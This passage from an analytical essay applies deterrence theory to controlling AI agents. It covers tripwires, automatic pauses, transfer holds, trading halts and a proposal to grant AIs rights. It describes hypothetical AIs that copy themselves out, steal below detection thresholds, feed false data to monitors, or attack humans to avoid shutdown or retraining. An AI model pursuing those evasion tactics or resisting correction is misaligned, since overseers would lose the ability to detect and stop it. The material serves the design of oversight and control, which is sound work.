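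They also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would warn others of its intentions. They don't fully resolve the circularity, but they offer a way to start without inspections, since intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and most AI companies have poor security.

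That starting point may not last, because companies have their own reasons to keep out thieves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) regard deterrence as promising, but in *Against racing to AGI* they warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security would also hide more of what a rival was doing, the condition under which states in Debs and Monteiro's model begin to attack on suspicion.

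Hendrycks and colleagues want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they needn't use missiles. States would then have less to lose by striking, which in the earlier numerical example meant fewer finished weapons but a larger share of mistaken strikes. This may be a good trade if the victim doesn't respond with something worse, since mistakenly ruining a training run is far less serious than mistakenly starting a war.

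Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates the likelihood of this scenario with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance of all three. These are one researcher's judgments, but they show how several fairly likely steps can combine into an unlikely outcome. Delaney also points out that the scenario depends on the speed of progress. If progress is too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is too slow, China can keep up and has no need for sabotage.

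The leading state could instead try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample other countries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be hard if those countries were already confident that the United States would gain that advantage and use it against them. If they were unsure, even imperfect reassurance might keep them from becoming afraid enough to attack. The difficulty of making a credible promise resembles the rising state's problem in Powell's example, where a promise about next year has little credibility if next year's balance of power will make it advantageous to break.

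The newest candidate for a clear red line comes from the companies. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and that each commit not to pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Governments could in principle use the same limits, which are far easier to state than "fully automated research". But Kaplan warns that perplexity has drawbacks. It leaves out reinforcement learning, so a laboratory could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Outsiders would also have to trust the laboratory's measurements, or find a way to check them without stealing the model.

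## Automatic responses and tripwires

A government that could measure a rival's model exactly would still have to decide whether to sabotage it, and might hesitate until it was too late. A company whose monitor raises an alarm faces a similar decision. One remedy is to decide beforehand, so that nobody has to choose whether to respond once the forbidden act happens.

A standing rule saves time. The imaginary company that took 42 hours to respond spent 24 of them deciding, so a standing rule would cut its response to 18 hours. It also removes the temptation to let a finished act stand. In Thompson's game, the AI steals if humans would lose more by sanctioning the theft (12) than by ignoring it (10). If a machine would impose the sanction regardless, the AI does better to trade, and the humans don't lose the 12. But if the AI miscalculates and steals anyway, the humans lose 2 more than if they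 had ignored the theft.

Political scientists call this tying one's hands. Reiter (2025), in the introduction to *Untied Hands*, traces its modern form to Schelling, who wrote that a credible threat should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". Schelling also advised on the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet computer will destroy humanity if anyone attacks the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets haven't yet announced it. An automatic rule against copying would likewise fail to deter an agent that didn't know about it.

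Tying one's hands can make backing down costly, as a tripwire is meant to do, or impossible, as the film's machine does.

### Tripwires and empty territory

A tripwire is something placed in the way of an attack so that the attack sets off a response. The standard example is the Western garrison in West Berlin, a city deep inside communist East Germany. Schelling asked what 12,000 Allied troops could do against the Soviet army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that their governments would then have had to respond.

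Altman thinks tripwires are often the best tool for deterring faits accomplis. A state that seizes an empty island is betting that the owner won't start a war over it, and the bet looks worse if the seizure means killing the owner's soldiers. Altman therefore considers the lack of Japanese troops on the Senkakus a serious vulnerability, and thinks that as China grows stronger, Japan is losing its chance to station them there gradually. But China could treat the deployment as a provocation, or even as a fait accompli by Japan. Altman also doubts that allied troops would always be enough, or that American ones would be worth the risk.

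Colas points out that most faits accomplis since 1990 in Altman's data took place where there was no garrison. This could be because garrisons deter, or because states already keep troops on the land they value and leave only the places they wouldn't fight for without troops. To tell which, researchers would have to compare garrisoned and ungarrisoned places of similar value. Colas also suggests that a rival may take the lack of a garrison as a sign that the owner doesn't care much about the territory.

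### Whether small forces deter

In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) argue that forces too small to affect the fighting add little to deterrence. Their first reason is that soldiers' deaths don't compel a government to escalate. In 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War, German attacks on two U.S. destroyers killed 126 Americans. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. American forces also eventually left Beirut and Mogadishu after suffering casualties there in 1983 and 1993.

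Their second reason is that an attacker may expect a response but think it can finish first. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of South Korea. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, heard that there might be 20,000, and declined. By September, North Korea put the number at 500 to 2,400. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, telling Kim that "Southerners and Americans should not have time to come to their senses."

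North Korea invaded in June, the United States intervened, and the war lasted three years. A tripwire is meant to ensure this kind of response, but the prospect of it had not deterred Stalin, who expected it to come too late. An AI that counted on finishing before humans could respond would be reasoning in much the same way.

The Korean case is limited evidence. Reiter and Poast don't claim that the American withdrawal was enough by itself to cause the invasion. Some historians instead think Stalin doubted American resolve after Secretary of State Dean Acheson appeared to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend. The plan to conquer all of South Korea was also brute force in Altman's sense, though Reiter and Poast call it a fait accompli.

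They also challenge the Berlin example. Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, so in their view the garrison had no attack to deter. This weakens Schelling's example but doesn't refute it, because governments seldom plan operations they have already ruled out, and the garrison may be one reason the Soviets ruled out an invasion.

Survey experiments give tripwires modest support. Musgrave and Ward (2021), in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, found that hypothetical attacks on American troops abroad increased Americans' support for escalation only a little, and that a desire for revenge explained the increase better than concern for the country's reputation. Real deaths might increase support more than hypothetical ones did.

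Other writers have more faith in small forces. In a doctoral dissertation, Slack argues that scholars have underestimated the political power of tripwires. An article in War on the Rocks contends that the United States doesn't need military superiority to deter faits accomplis, and that allies can make themselves much less vulnerable by garrisoning territory and showing that they will fight for it. It concedes that this is hard on uninhabited islands and in mountain passes.

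The two sides may partly be describing different kinds of attack. Reiter and Poast's main cases are invasions by large armies, which a few hundred soldiers could not stop. A force that size could still spoil a landing that was meant to be bloodless, because troops already there can respond immediately. Colas notes that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to make it fail.

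An AI company could set up a political tripwire by promising customers and regulators that it would suspend a product for a week if any agent copied itself to an outside server. Managers who ignored such an incident would face lawsuits and embarrassment. They could still argue that the incident didn't count, much as governments find loopholes in alliance treaties.

A tripwire against an AI would also have to reveal the AI's unauthorized act, which might otherwise go unnoticed. The Berlin garrison didn't have to do this because, as the strategist Glenn Snyder observed in 1961, a Soviet attack would have been obvious. Security teams already plant decoy files and passwords that no legitimate task requires, so that any use of them raises an alarm. These decoys speed up detection, but they don't make anyone more willing to respond.

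### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

The Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. In the early 1980s it considered letting a computer alone give the order, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*. The system it deployed, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, was only partly automatic. It went on duty in 1985, according to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, the officer who perfected it.

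*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how Perimeter worked. Once someone had turned it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

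An early public account, Blair (1993), described the Soviet Perimeter system as allowing thousands of warheads to launch automatically. But Reiter's chapter *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* concludes that no state, including the Soviet Union, has given a computer the ability to carry out a threat of war without humans. Under Perimeter, an official in a bunker could in principle refuse to launch.

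Perimeter mainly addressed one of Wohlstetter's hurdles, getting the order to the weapons after an attack. It did little to deter while it was secret. American intelligence tracked an exercise of the system in November 1984 and saw two missiles launched 40 minutes apart, which looked like an ordinary test. A secret system can still benefit its owner, because leaders who are confident that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

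Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, proposed going further in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argued that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to decide. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, and a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes. Under their proposal, the president would approve a set of responses in advance, and an AI would then detect an attack, choose among those responses and order the strike.

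Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact, whereas this system would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that AI fails often, and that it can't learn nuclear war by repetition as a program learns the board game Go. They also discuss the alternative of building forces that could absorb a surprise attack and retaliate later, so that a country wouldn't need to decide in six minutes. They object that this would mean accepting many American deaths and radically changing the country's plans for new weapons.

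There is some evidence that automation makes threats more effective. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report experiments with more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. When an automated system would carry out the threat, the public was over 13 percentage points more likely to believe it, and the members of Parliament were 9 points more likely to favor backing down.

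Oddly, the members of Parliament did not find the automated threat more believable on average. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain of their estimates and wanted to avoid a disaster. The 2025 paper also found that automated threats increased public support for military spending, compared with vague threats that didn't mention nuclear weapons, so a threat that succeeds once may provoke the target into preparing for the next confrontation.

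A government would struggle to prove that its system was automatic, because showing an enemy the code might reveal a weakness. A company could prove it to its agents more easily by letting them see the same rule operate on minor violations every day.

Reiter argues that governments avoid tying their hands because they want to stay out of the wrong war. But in crisis games described in Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, players who feared losing control of their forces often wanted to automate the launch completely. According to a Modern War Institute article, North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Neither is strong evidence against Reiter, since players in a game risk nothing and an announcement doesn't prove that a computer controls the launch.

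### The false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites set off an alarm indicating that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. *Army of None*, Paul Scharre's 2018 book on autonomous weapons, describes how the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide what to tell the Soviet command. Ground radars had detected nothing. Petrov thought the chance of a real attack was about even, but he reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off cloud tops had triggered the alarm.

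Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody can know whether he prevented a war. But a program set to retaliate on a satellite warning would have retaliated. Human delay was valuable because it gave people time to compare the warning with other evidence.

Perimeter was not yet on duty, but this error would not have triggered the system as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it. They say it monitored for ground tremors, radiation and lost contact with Moscow, none of which sunlight on clouds would cause. The danger of an automatic response therefore depends heavily on its trigger. A system that waits for physical damage is harder to fool than one that acts on a prediction, but it responds later.

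### Which responses are cheap enough to automate

Even a warning system that never misses an attack can be wrong nearly every time it sounds. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and the system gives a false alarm once in 20 years. Over 1,000 years it will give about 50 false alarms and one real one, so only about 2 percent of its alarms will be real.

Requiring a second sensor to agree can make false alarms far rarer. If two sensors each gave a false alarm once in 20 years, and their errors were independent, both would give one in the same hour only about once in 3.5 million years. The radars helped Petrov because reflected sunlight didn't affect them. A second satellite of the same design might have made the same mistake as the first.

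With a single sensor, an automatic response is worthwhile only if the response itself causes little loss. Suppose the one real attack would cause a loss of 100, and assume generously that an automatic response would always prevent that loss, either by stopping the attack or by deterring it.

| Automatic response | Cost each time | Cost of 50 false alarms | Worth automating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent for an hour | 0.1 | 5 | Yes |
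| Halt a whole service for a day | 1 | 50 | Yes |
| Permanently retire a model | 10 | 500 | No |
| Retaliate at a cost equal to the attack | 100 | 5,000 | No |

The loss from each response has to be less than about 2. Even perfect deterrence wouldn't make the response worthwhile in the last two rows, because deterring the attacker doesn't prevent false alarms.

Alarms about AI agents are likely to be much more frequent than nuclear attacks, but the same reasoning applies. In the earlier example, where one alert in twenty was genuine, halting an agent meant a loss of 1 to prevent an average loss of 0.5, so the company investigated first. If a brief pause means a loss of only 0.1, the company should pause the agent on every alert and investigate while it is stopped. OpenAI's automatic stop for jobs that reach the internet is a response of this kind.

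A pause does little harm only if people can safely reverse it. Pausing an agent that is drafting a report wastes an hour, but a pause could cause a blackout if the agent is balancing a power grid.

A pause is also a weak punishment, since the agent may lose only time. It deters mainly by denial, because it can stop an act that is still under way. But it can also make later punishment more credible, because humans have more reason to respond while most of the loss is still recoverable, and because the agent stays within their reach while they decide.

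More drastic automatic punishments can weaken deterrence if they fall on innocent agents. Suppose an automatic system retrains 95 percent of offenders but also 40 percent of obedient agents. Breaking the rule then raises an agent's chance of retraining by 55 percentage points. Suppose human investigators instead catch and retrain only 70 percent of offenders, but wrongly retrain only 5 percent of obedient agents. Breaking the rule then raises the chance by 65 points, so the investigators deter more. Lonergan similarly warns that automation can undermine reassurance if the target doubts that anyone could call off the punishment.

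All this fits Reiter's account of why governments avoid automatic commitments to war. Reiter acknowledges that people may accept binding rules in other areas, such as criminal sentencing, when credibility matters more than flexibility. A company gives up very little flexibility by automating a pause it can end an hour later.

### Staying below the threshold

An AI may learn where the threshold lies and stay below it. A rule that responds only to losses above 10 does nothing about a hundred losses of 9, which add up to 900. States already behave this way. War on the Rocks describes North Korea's small attacks on the South as probes calibrated to minimize the chance of crossing the threshold for US and South Korean retaliation. *Salami Tactics* emphasizes that small gains can snowball when rivals always know that a major war is possible.

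A rule can count losses over a longer period, so that many small ones eventually trigger it. It can also leave something to chance, as Schelling recommended for nuclear threats. If each theft of 9 carried a 30 percent chance of a penalty of 40, the AI would lose an average of 12 to gain 9, and there would be no safe amount to take. But a rule sensitive enough to respond to small losses will also catch more innocent agents.

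Even a fixed threshold is useful if it forces an AI to act slowly. If an AI that could have taken 900 in a minute has to spread the thefts over months, people have time to notice a pattern. They still have to be willing to respond, and the individual thefts may not persuade them to.

### Whether the automatic system can be trusted

The automatic system is software, so an AI might be able to affect it. Schwartz and Horowitz raise a similar worry about nuclear systems, which a hostile government or group might hack to start a war between its enemies or to weaken a country's ability to retaliate. An AI that could influence the system's sensor data might make it miss a real act or respond to one that never happened. In 1983 sunlight produced the false data by accident, but an AI could try to make false data convincing.

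This is a reason to automate with simple rules and separate equipment. A relay that cuts the power when a meter passes a fixed limit has no judgment to manipulate, and engineers can test it thoroughly. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that replacing hard-coded rules like Perimeter's with opaque machine learning could make the system's decisions harder for humans to understand. They add that people tend to trust computers too much, so a human supervisor might approve whatever the system recommended.

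Simple rules may not be enough to identify complicated acts. A meter can measure how much data leaves a building, but it can't show whether an agent is stealing that data or delivering it to a customer. To respond automatically to such acts, a company may have to let another AI judge them, and then it has to trust that AI.

A second AI helps less if the two are likely to go wrong together. If each has a 5 percent chance of being misaligned and the causes are unrelated, there is a 0.25 percent chance that both are misaligned. If a flaw in shared training data would affect both, that chance could be as high as 5 percent, and the second AI would offer no protection against that flaw. Even an aligned monitor can make mistakes, and it may act before anyone has time to correct it.

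A company can limit the damage by restricting what the monitor can do. A monitor that can only pause other agents might still miss a theft or interrupt honest work, but it can't retire a model or shut off a city's electricity by mistake. The company would still need enough people to review each pause, or the monitor's decisions could become final because nobody had time to look at them.

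## Making a quick seizure fail or not worth attempting

An automatic pause still has to take effect before the AI has finished. A company can avoid that race with remedies that don't require humans to be fast. It can make the seizure take longer, make losses easier to recover, keep less that is worth seizing within the AI's reach, or give the AI a better reason to hold back.

### Making irreversible acts wait

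Suppose the imaginary company that takes 42 hours to respond starts holding every large transfer to an outside server for 48 hours. An agent that could have copied itself in minutes now has to wait two days, which gives the company six hours more than it needs to stop it. But the hold helps only if somebody looks at the request during the wait. Similarly, Railway's 48-hour window for undoing a deletion would not help a customer who noticed the deletion on the third day.

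The company could also require several people to approve a transfer. If three reviewers judge independently and each has an 80 percent chance of spotting a malicious request, the request gets past all three less than 1 percent of the time. If they all rely on the same AI-written summary, that could rise to nearly 20 percent.

Another option is to release access in stages. If an agent can send only 10 gigabytes an hour out of the building, copying a one-terabyte model takes 100 hours, compared with 13 minutes over the fastest connection considered earlier. The cap doesn't protect a password, though, because a password is only a few bytes long.

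The main objection to delay is that it makes agents less useful. Waghmare and Sufi classify sending anything to an outsider as irreversible, so a two-day hold on every irreversible act would delay every email to a customer. Customers would soon switch to a company whose agents answered at once. A sensible company would hold the deletion of a backup for days but an ordinary email for seconds, if at all, so an agent could still leak a secret by email.

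### Trading halts in March 2020

American stock exchanges have used compulsory delays, known as circuit breakers, since 1988. Under the current rules, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. Circuit breakers had halted the market only once before 2020, but in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, they halted it four times in ten days.

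*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts appear to have calmed the market "without causing harm". Prices became less volatile soon after trading resumed, and every stock in the index had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group consisted of the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advisers from trading firms, so it was judging its members' own rules. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, also found that selling pressure eased after the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results, with volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rising just after reopening, but trading volume also increasing and buyers returning to the stocks that had fallen hardest.

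Even a very short halt can help. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that after a five-second trading pause during the May 2010 crash, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. The pause gave trading programs enough time to adjust but was too short for people to work out what had happened. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news were moving the market.

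Halts may also cause some of the trouble they are meant to prevent. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a model by the finance professor Hui Chen and colleagues. In it, investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt sell before it begins, which pushes prices closer to the threshold. Traders call this the magnet effect. Data on stock index futures from 2013 to 2020 broadly fit the model, since prices became more volatile as the market approached a threshold. The WFE instead found that traders held back just before the March 2020 halts, but four halts in one crisis are too few to settle the disagreement.

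China's experience suggests that a tight threshold is risky. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading after a 5 percent fall. The breaker halted trading on two of the first four days, and China quickly abolished the rule. Chen also doubts that the American halts of 2020 were necessary, because the market showed no obvious signs of breaking down beforehand.

An AI could respond to an approaching limit much as Chen's investors do. If a company suspends any agent that makes ten suspicious transfers, an agent that has made nine has a reason to move everything it wants in the tenth. A hold on every transfer avoids this problem because it is always in force, so the agent can't rush to act before it starts.

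The 2020 halts also had gaps. CME, the main American futures exchange, did not receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and halted trading manually about a minute late, after about 4,400 contracts had traded. The 7 and 13 percent rules also stop applying at 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the market closes. An AI planning a theft would look for an exemption like this, whereas panicked investors are unlikely to time their selling around it.

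Stock exchanges can tolerate halts partly because they all stop together, so none loses business to a rival. An AI company that imposed long waits on its own could lose business to rivals that didn't. A law or an industry agreement could set the same waiting period for every company it covered, though companies in countries without such a rule would still have an advantage.

### Making losses recoverable

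A good backup raises the recoverable share, the part of a loss that a response can still win back, and so gives humans more reason to respond. Fallback systems, such as the backup power that Gruetzemacher recommends, can also reduce the losses that a response causes. In the earlier example of the seized cloud-computing firm, outsiders would leave the AI in control because they would lose 10 by doing so and 12 by cutting the firm's electricity. If the hospital that relied on the firm could switch to another provider, they might lose only 3 by cutting the power.

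But some kinds of recovery make a seizure more likely to last, because they reduce the harm and so give humans less reason to respond. Suppose an agent seizes a block of computers and pushes the customers' work off them. If the company can move that work to spare machines, its loss falls from 10 to 1. It then has little reason to spend 4 on evicting the agent, so the agent keeps the computers.

Recovery discourages an AI only if it takes away something the AI wanted. If an AI locks a company's files and demands money to unlock them, a backup removes most of its leverage, but the backup makes no difference if the AI wants a copy of the files.

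| Loss | What humans can restore | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | The data, from a separate copy | Recent work and time offline |
| Stolen customer records | Nothing, since the company still has its own copy | Secrecy |
| Escaped copy of an AI | Control, if they find every copy | Whatever the AI did in the meantime |
| Wrecked transformer | Electricity, if a spare is in stock | Harm done during the blackout |
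| Stolen money | Payments that banks can still reverse | Money the thief has spent |
| Deaths | Nothing | The lives |

Trading halts are a small example of how rules can make recovery possible. The exchanges canceled about 5,000 options trades that went through after the four halts should have stopped them. They could do this because they kept the records and had authority over both sides of each trade. A company whose secret is on a foreign server has neither the records nor the authority.

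Backup systems also need testing. In 2019, while preparing to test how they would reopen after a 20 percent fall, the exchanges discovered that they had planned to reopen in different ways. The MWCB Working Group also wanted a separate organization to calculate the index that triggers the halts, because an error in the calculation could have reached all three feeds that carried the index to the exchanges. An AI that slowly corrupted a database could create the same problem, because each new backup would copy the damage.

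Backups make limited seizures less damaging, but they don't help much against a takeover. Recovery depends on people still controlling the buildings, the spare machines and the staff needed for the work. An AI that has taken control of those can delete the backups or lock everyone out, and one that is still inside the network can repeat the attack as soon as the company restores its systems.

### Producing nothing to steal

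An AI can't seize goods that nobody has made yet, however fast it is. In one of Thompson's models, described earlier, the humans therefore produce a surplus of zinc only after the AI has paid for it. The model adapts work by the economist Peter Leeson on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, so the numbers are illustrative. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

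| | AI steals | AI looks elsewhere | AI trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans produce a surplus | 15, −8 | 6, 6 | 10, 10 |
| Humans produce only for themselves | 1, −1 | 6, 2 | 8, 10 |

If there is a surplus, the AI steals it, because 15 is more than it could get any other way. If there isn't, it does best to pay in advance and wait for the zinc, which is worth 8 to it instead of 10 because of the delay. A less patient AI might value the delayed zinc at only 5. It would then look elsewhere, and the humans would stay poor, though it wouldn't steal from them.

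Humans must also deliver what the AI pays for. In Thompson's model, if they take the payment and deliver nothing, the AI seizes what little they have. Delivering is therefore better for them, but only because the model ignores the effort they would save by cheating. If cheating saved them effort worth 3 units and the AI could seize only 1 unit from them, they would cheat, and an AI that expected this would not pay.

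The model also leaves out what humans have already produced, such as warehouses, power stations and data centers, which an AI with one chance to steal could take. Withholding works better for things an AI needs continually, such as electricity, repairs and new chips. An AI that seized a data center would still need a continuing supply of spare parts, and a supplier that made parts only to order would have no stockpile for the AI to take.

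Thompson also considers AIs that can steal repeatedly. In one version, people can move their production to the territory of a rival AI. In another, they cannot move it, but they produce less after the AI has taken everything. In both, a patient AI takes only part of what people make, so that there is more to take later. Suppose taking everything yields 10 now and 2 in every later period, while taking part yields 6 each time. The AI takes only part if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. People then keep some of what they make, but the AI still steals the rest.

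These results conflict with a proposal by some researchers to make AIs safer by training them to care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. In Thompson's models, a powerful AI of that kind would take everything at once and never pay in advance.

### Whether an AI would need what humans make

Thompson's argument for withholding output depends on the AI wanting that output. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *Virginia Law Review*) gives the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in billings, so she hires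 the accountant.

Unlike the lawyer, an AI can copy itself, so it needn't run out of time, but it could still run out of chips. If every hour of computing spent on repairing servers was an hour taken from its main goal, it might pay people to do the repairs. People don't need AI chips to live, so employing them would use little of the AI's limited computing.

If the AI were short of energy instead, people would compete with it for that energy. Suppose a robot can repair a server with 2 units of energy, while supporting a human worker through the same job takes 10. The AI would rather use the robot, and might also take the energy people live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that in this case trade would not protect humans.

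They expect AIs eventually to become better than humans at every task the AIs value, but think trade could continue long after that. More capable AIs would give up more valuable work by doing routine tasks, and might also end an energy shortage by designing better power stations. Trade might continue for these reasons, but human safety would then depend on which resource happens to be scarce. They acknowledge that people might have to find new kinds of work every few years as AI improved. Withholding labor therefore looks like a useful bargaining tool during a transition, but a poor one to rely on indefinitely.

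Humans could also threaten to make a seizure worthless to an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. They think the loss would be severe for AIs but fairly modest for people, because most human computing runs on ordinary chips. The harm to people would grow as hospitals and banks came to depend on AI. The threat works better against a takeover than against a limited seizure, because humans would not cripple chip production over one stolen database.

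### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI

Salib and Goldstein mainly propose making peace more attractive to the AI. They begin with a game in which humans and a misaligned AI each decide whether to attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI, and the AI attacks by permanently disempowering humans. Each cell again gives the AI's payoff first.

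| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up with 1,000 when they could each have had 3,000.

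Threatening the AI with extra penalties doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down or retrain it. A promise not to shut it down might help, but only if the prize is large enough and the AI believes the promise. In one version of the game, humans give up 1,500 of their 5,000 by treating an obedient AI better. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, which is more than the 1,000 it would get from fighting. But if the original prize is only 3,999, no transfer works. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000, leaving themselves less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. The AI would also doubt the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

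The two sides could not simply sign a peace treaty either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose enabling ordinary commerce by letting AIs make enforceable contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. For example, an AI could sell a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. Contract rights would let it hold the buyer to the deal, property rights would let it keep the payment, and the right to sue would discourage people from destroying it.

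In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. But an attack can happen only once, and trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than 5,000.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The AI now does better to trade if it expects humans to trade, but it still does better to attack if it expects them to attack. The more trade is worth, the less trust the AI needs. If trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks humans are less than 50 percent likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights while AIs are still weak would require humans to give something up, and would therefore be a convincing sign that they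 meant to cooperate.

Their calculation leaves out discounting, or giving less weight to later gains. They say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but this is true only if the discount is small. Suppose the company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of retiring the model after each exchange. The AI can then expect about 1,000 exchanges, worth 3,000 in total, so it does better to attack and get 5,000. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the chance of retirement is below about 1 in 1,667 per exchange. An AI that traded every minute would need to expect only a little over a day of further trading, but one that traded once a week would need to expect 32 years.

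In the model, an attacker also ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it earned before attacking. In reality, an AI might keep its earlier earnings, so only the prospect of future trade would deter it. After 10,000 peaceful exchanges, it could still gain by attacking if it expected only 1,000 more exchanges.

There is some evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. However, the people in these studies may have come to trust or like one another as well as profiting, whereas an AI might profit without developing such feelings.

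### How better terms reduce the need for punishment

Every attack in the game is an attempt to win everything, so the game contains no limited seizures. The threshold for deterring an AI by punishment does cover limited seizures. It depends on the AI's gain from an unpunished seizure (S), its loss if humans punish it (P) and its payoff from restraint.

Suppose S is 10, P is 20, and the AI expects its company to retire it soon, so restraint is worth −10. Humans need a greater than two in three chance of punishing a seizure to deter it, since (10 + 10) / (10 + 20) = 2/3. If the AI could keep earning money and buying computing time after retirement, restraint might be worth 5, and the required chance would fall to one in six, as in the earlier example. A government that could punish only 30 percent of seizures would fail to deter the AI in the first case but would deter it in the second, even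 though it responds no faster.

If AIs had rights, humans would also have more to take away from them. A court could fine an AI that owned money, or bar it from some kinds of business, as it might an attorney who broke the rules. These penalties can be small for small offenses.

### Whether rights would make AIs more dangerous

An AI could, however, use its earnings to become harder to deter. Suppose wealth raised its gain from an unpunished seizure from 10 to 30. The chance of punishment needed to deter it would rise from one in six to one in two. That is still below two in three, but the AI could also spend its money on hidden servers, which would reduce the real chance of punishment. If humans could seize its wealth, raising its loss from punishment to 50, the required chance would fall to about 31 percent. Whether rights help therefore depends partly on whether courts can seize the AI's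 property.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to AIs that humans can easily control, or to AIs so powerful that they have nothing to fear or gain from humans. Rights matter for the AIs in between, which in their model would attack almost at once if they had no rights. At worst, rights could delay the conflict until the AI was much stronger.

This reply depends heavily on conflict being nearly certain without rights. If the true chance of conflict were 10 percent, rights that made AIs richer and more independent could increase the danger. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the delay could also be disastrous, because humans might have beaten the weaker AI but would have no hope against the stronger one.

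They would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve its own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. The penalty for breaking these rules would depend on how much the violation helped the AI escape control, since the violation might not have caused any harm yet. They would also deny AIs any right to reproduce freely or broad right to privacy. An AI that valued those freedoms would find restraint less attractive than would one that only wanted to trade.

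Withdrawing rights could be difficult once AIs owned businesses and had millions of customers. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite against AI rights if an AI did something frightening, such as attempting a takeover. But an AI that took a little at a time and stayed a useful trading partner might never frighten people enough to unite them.
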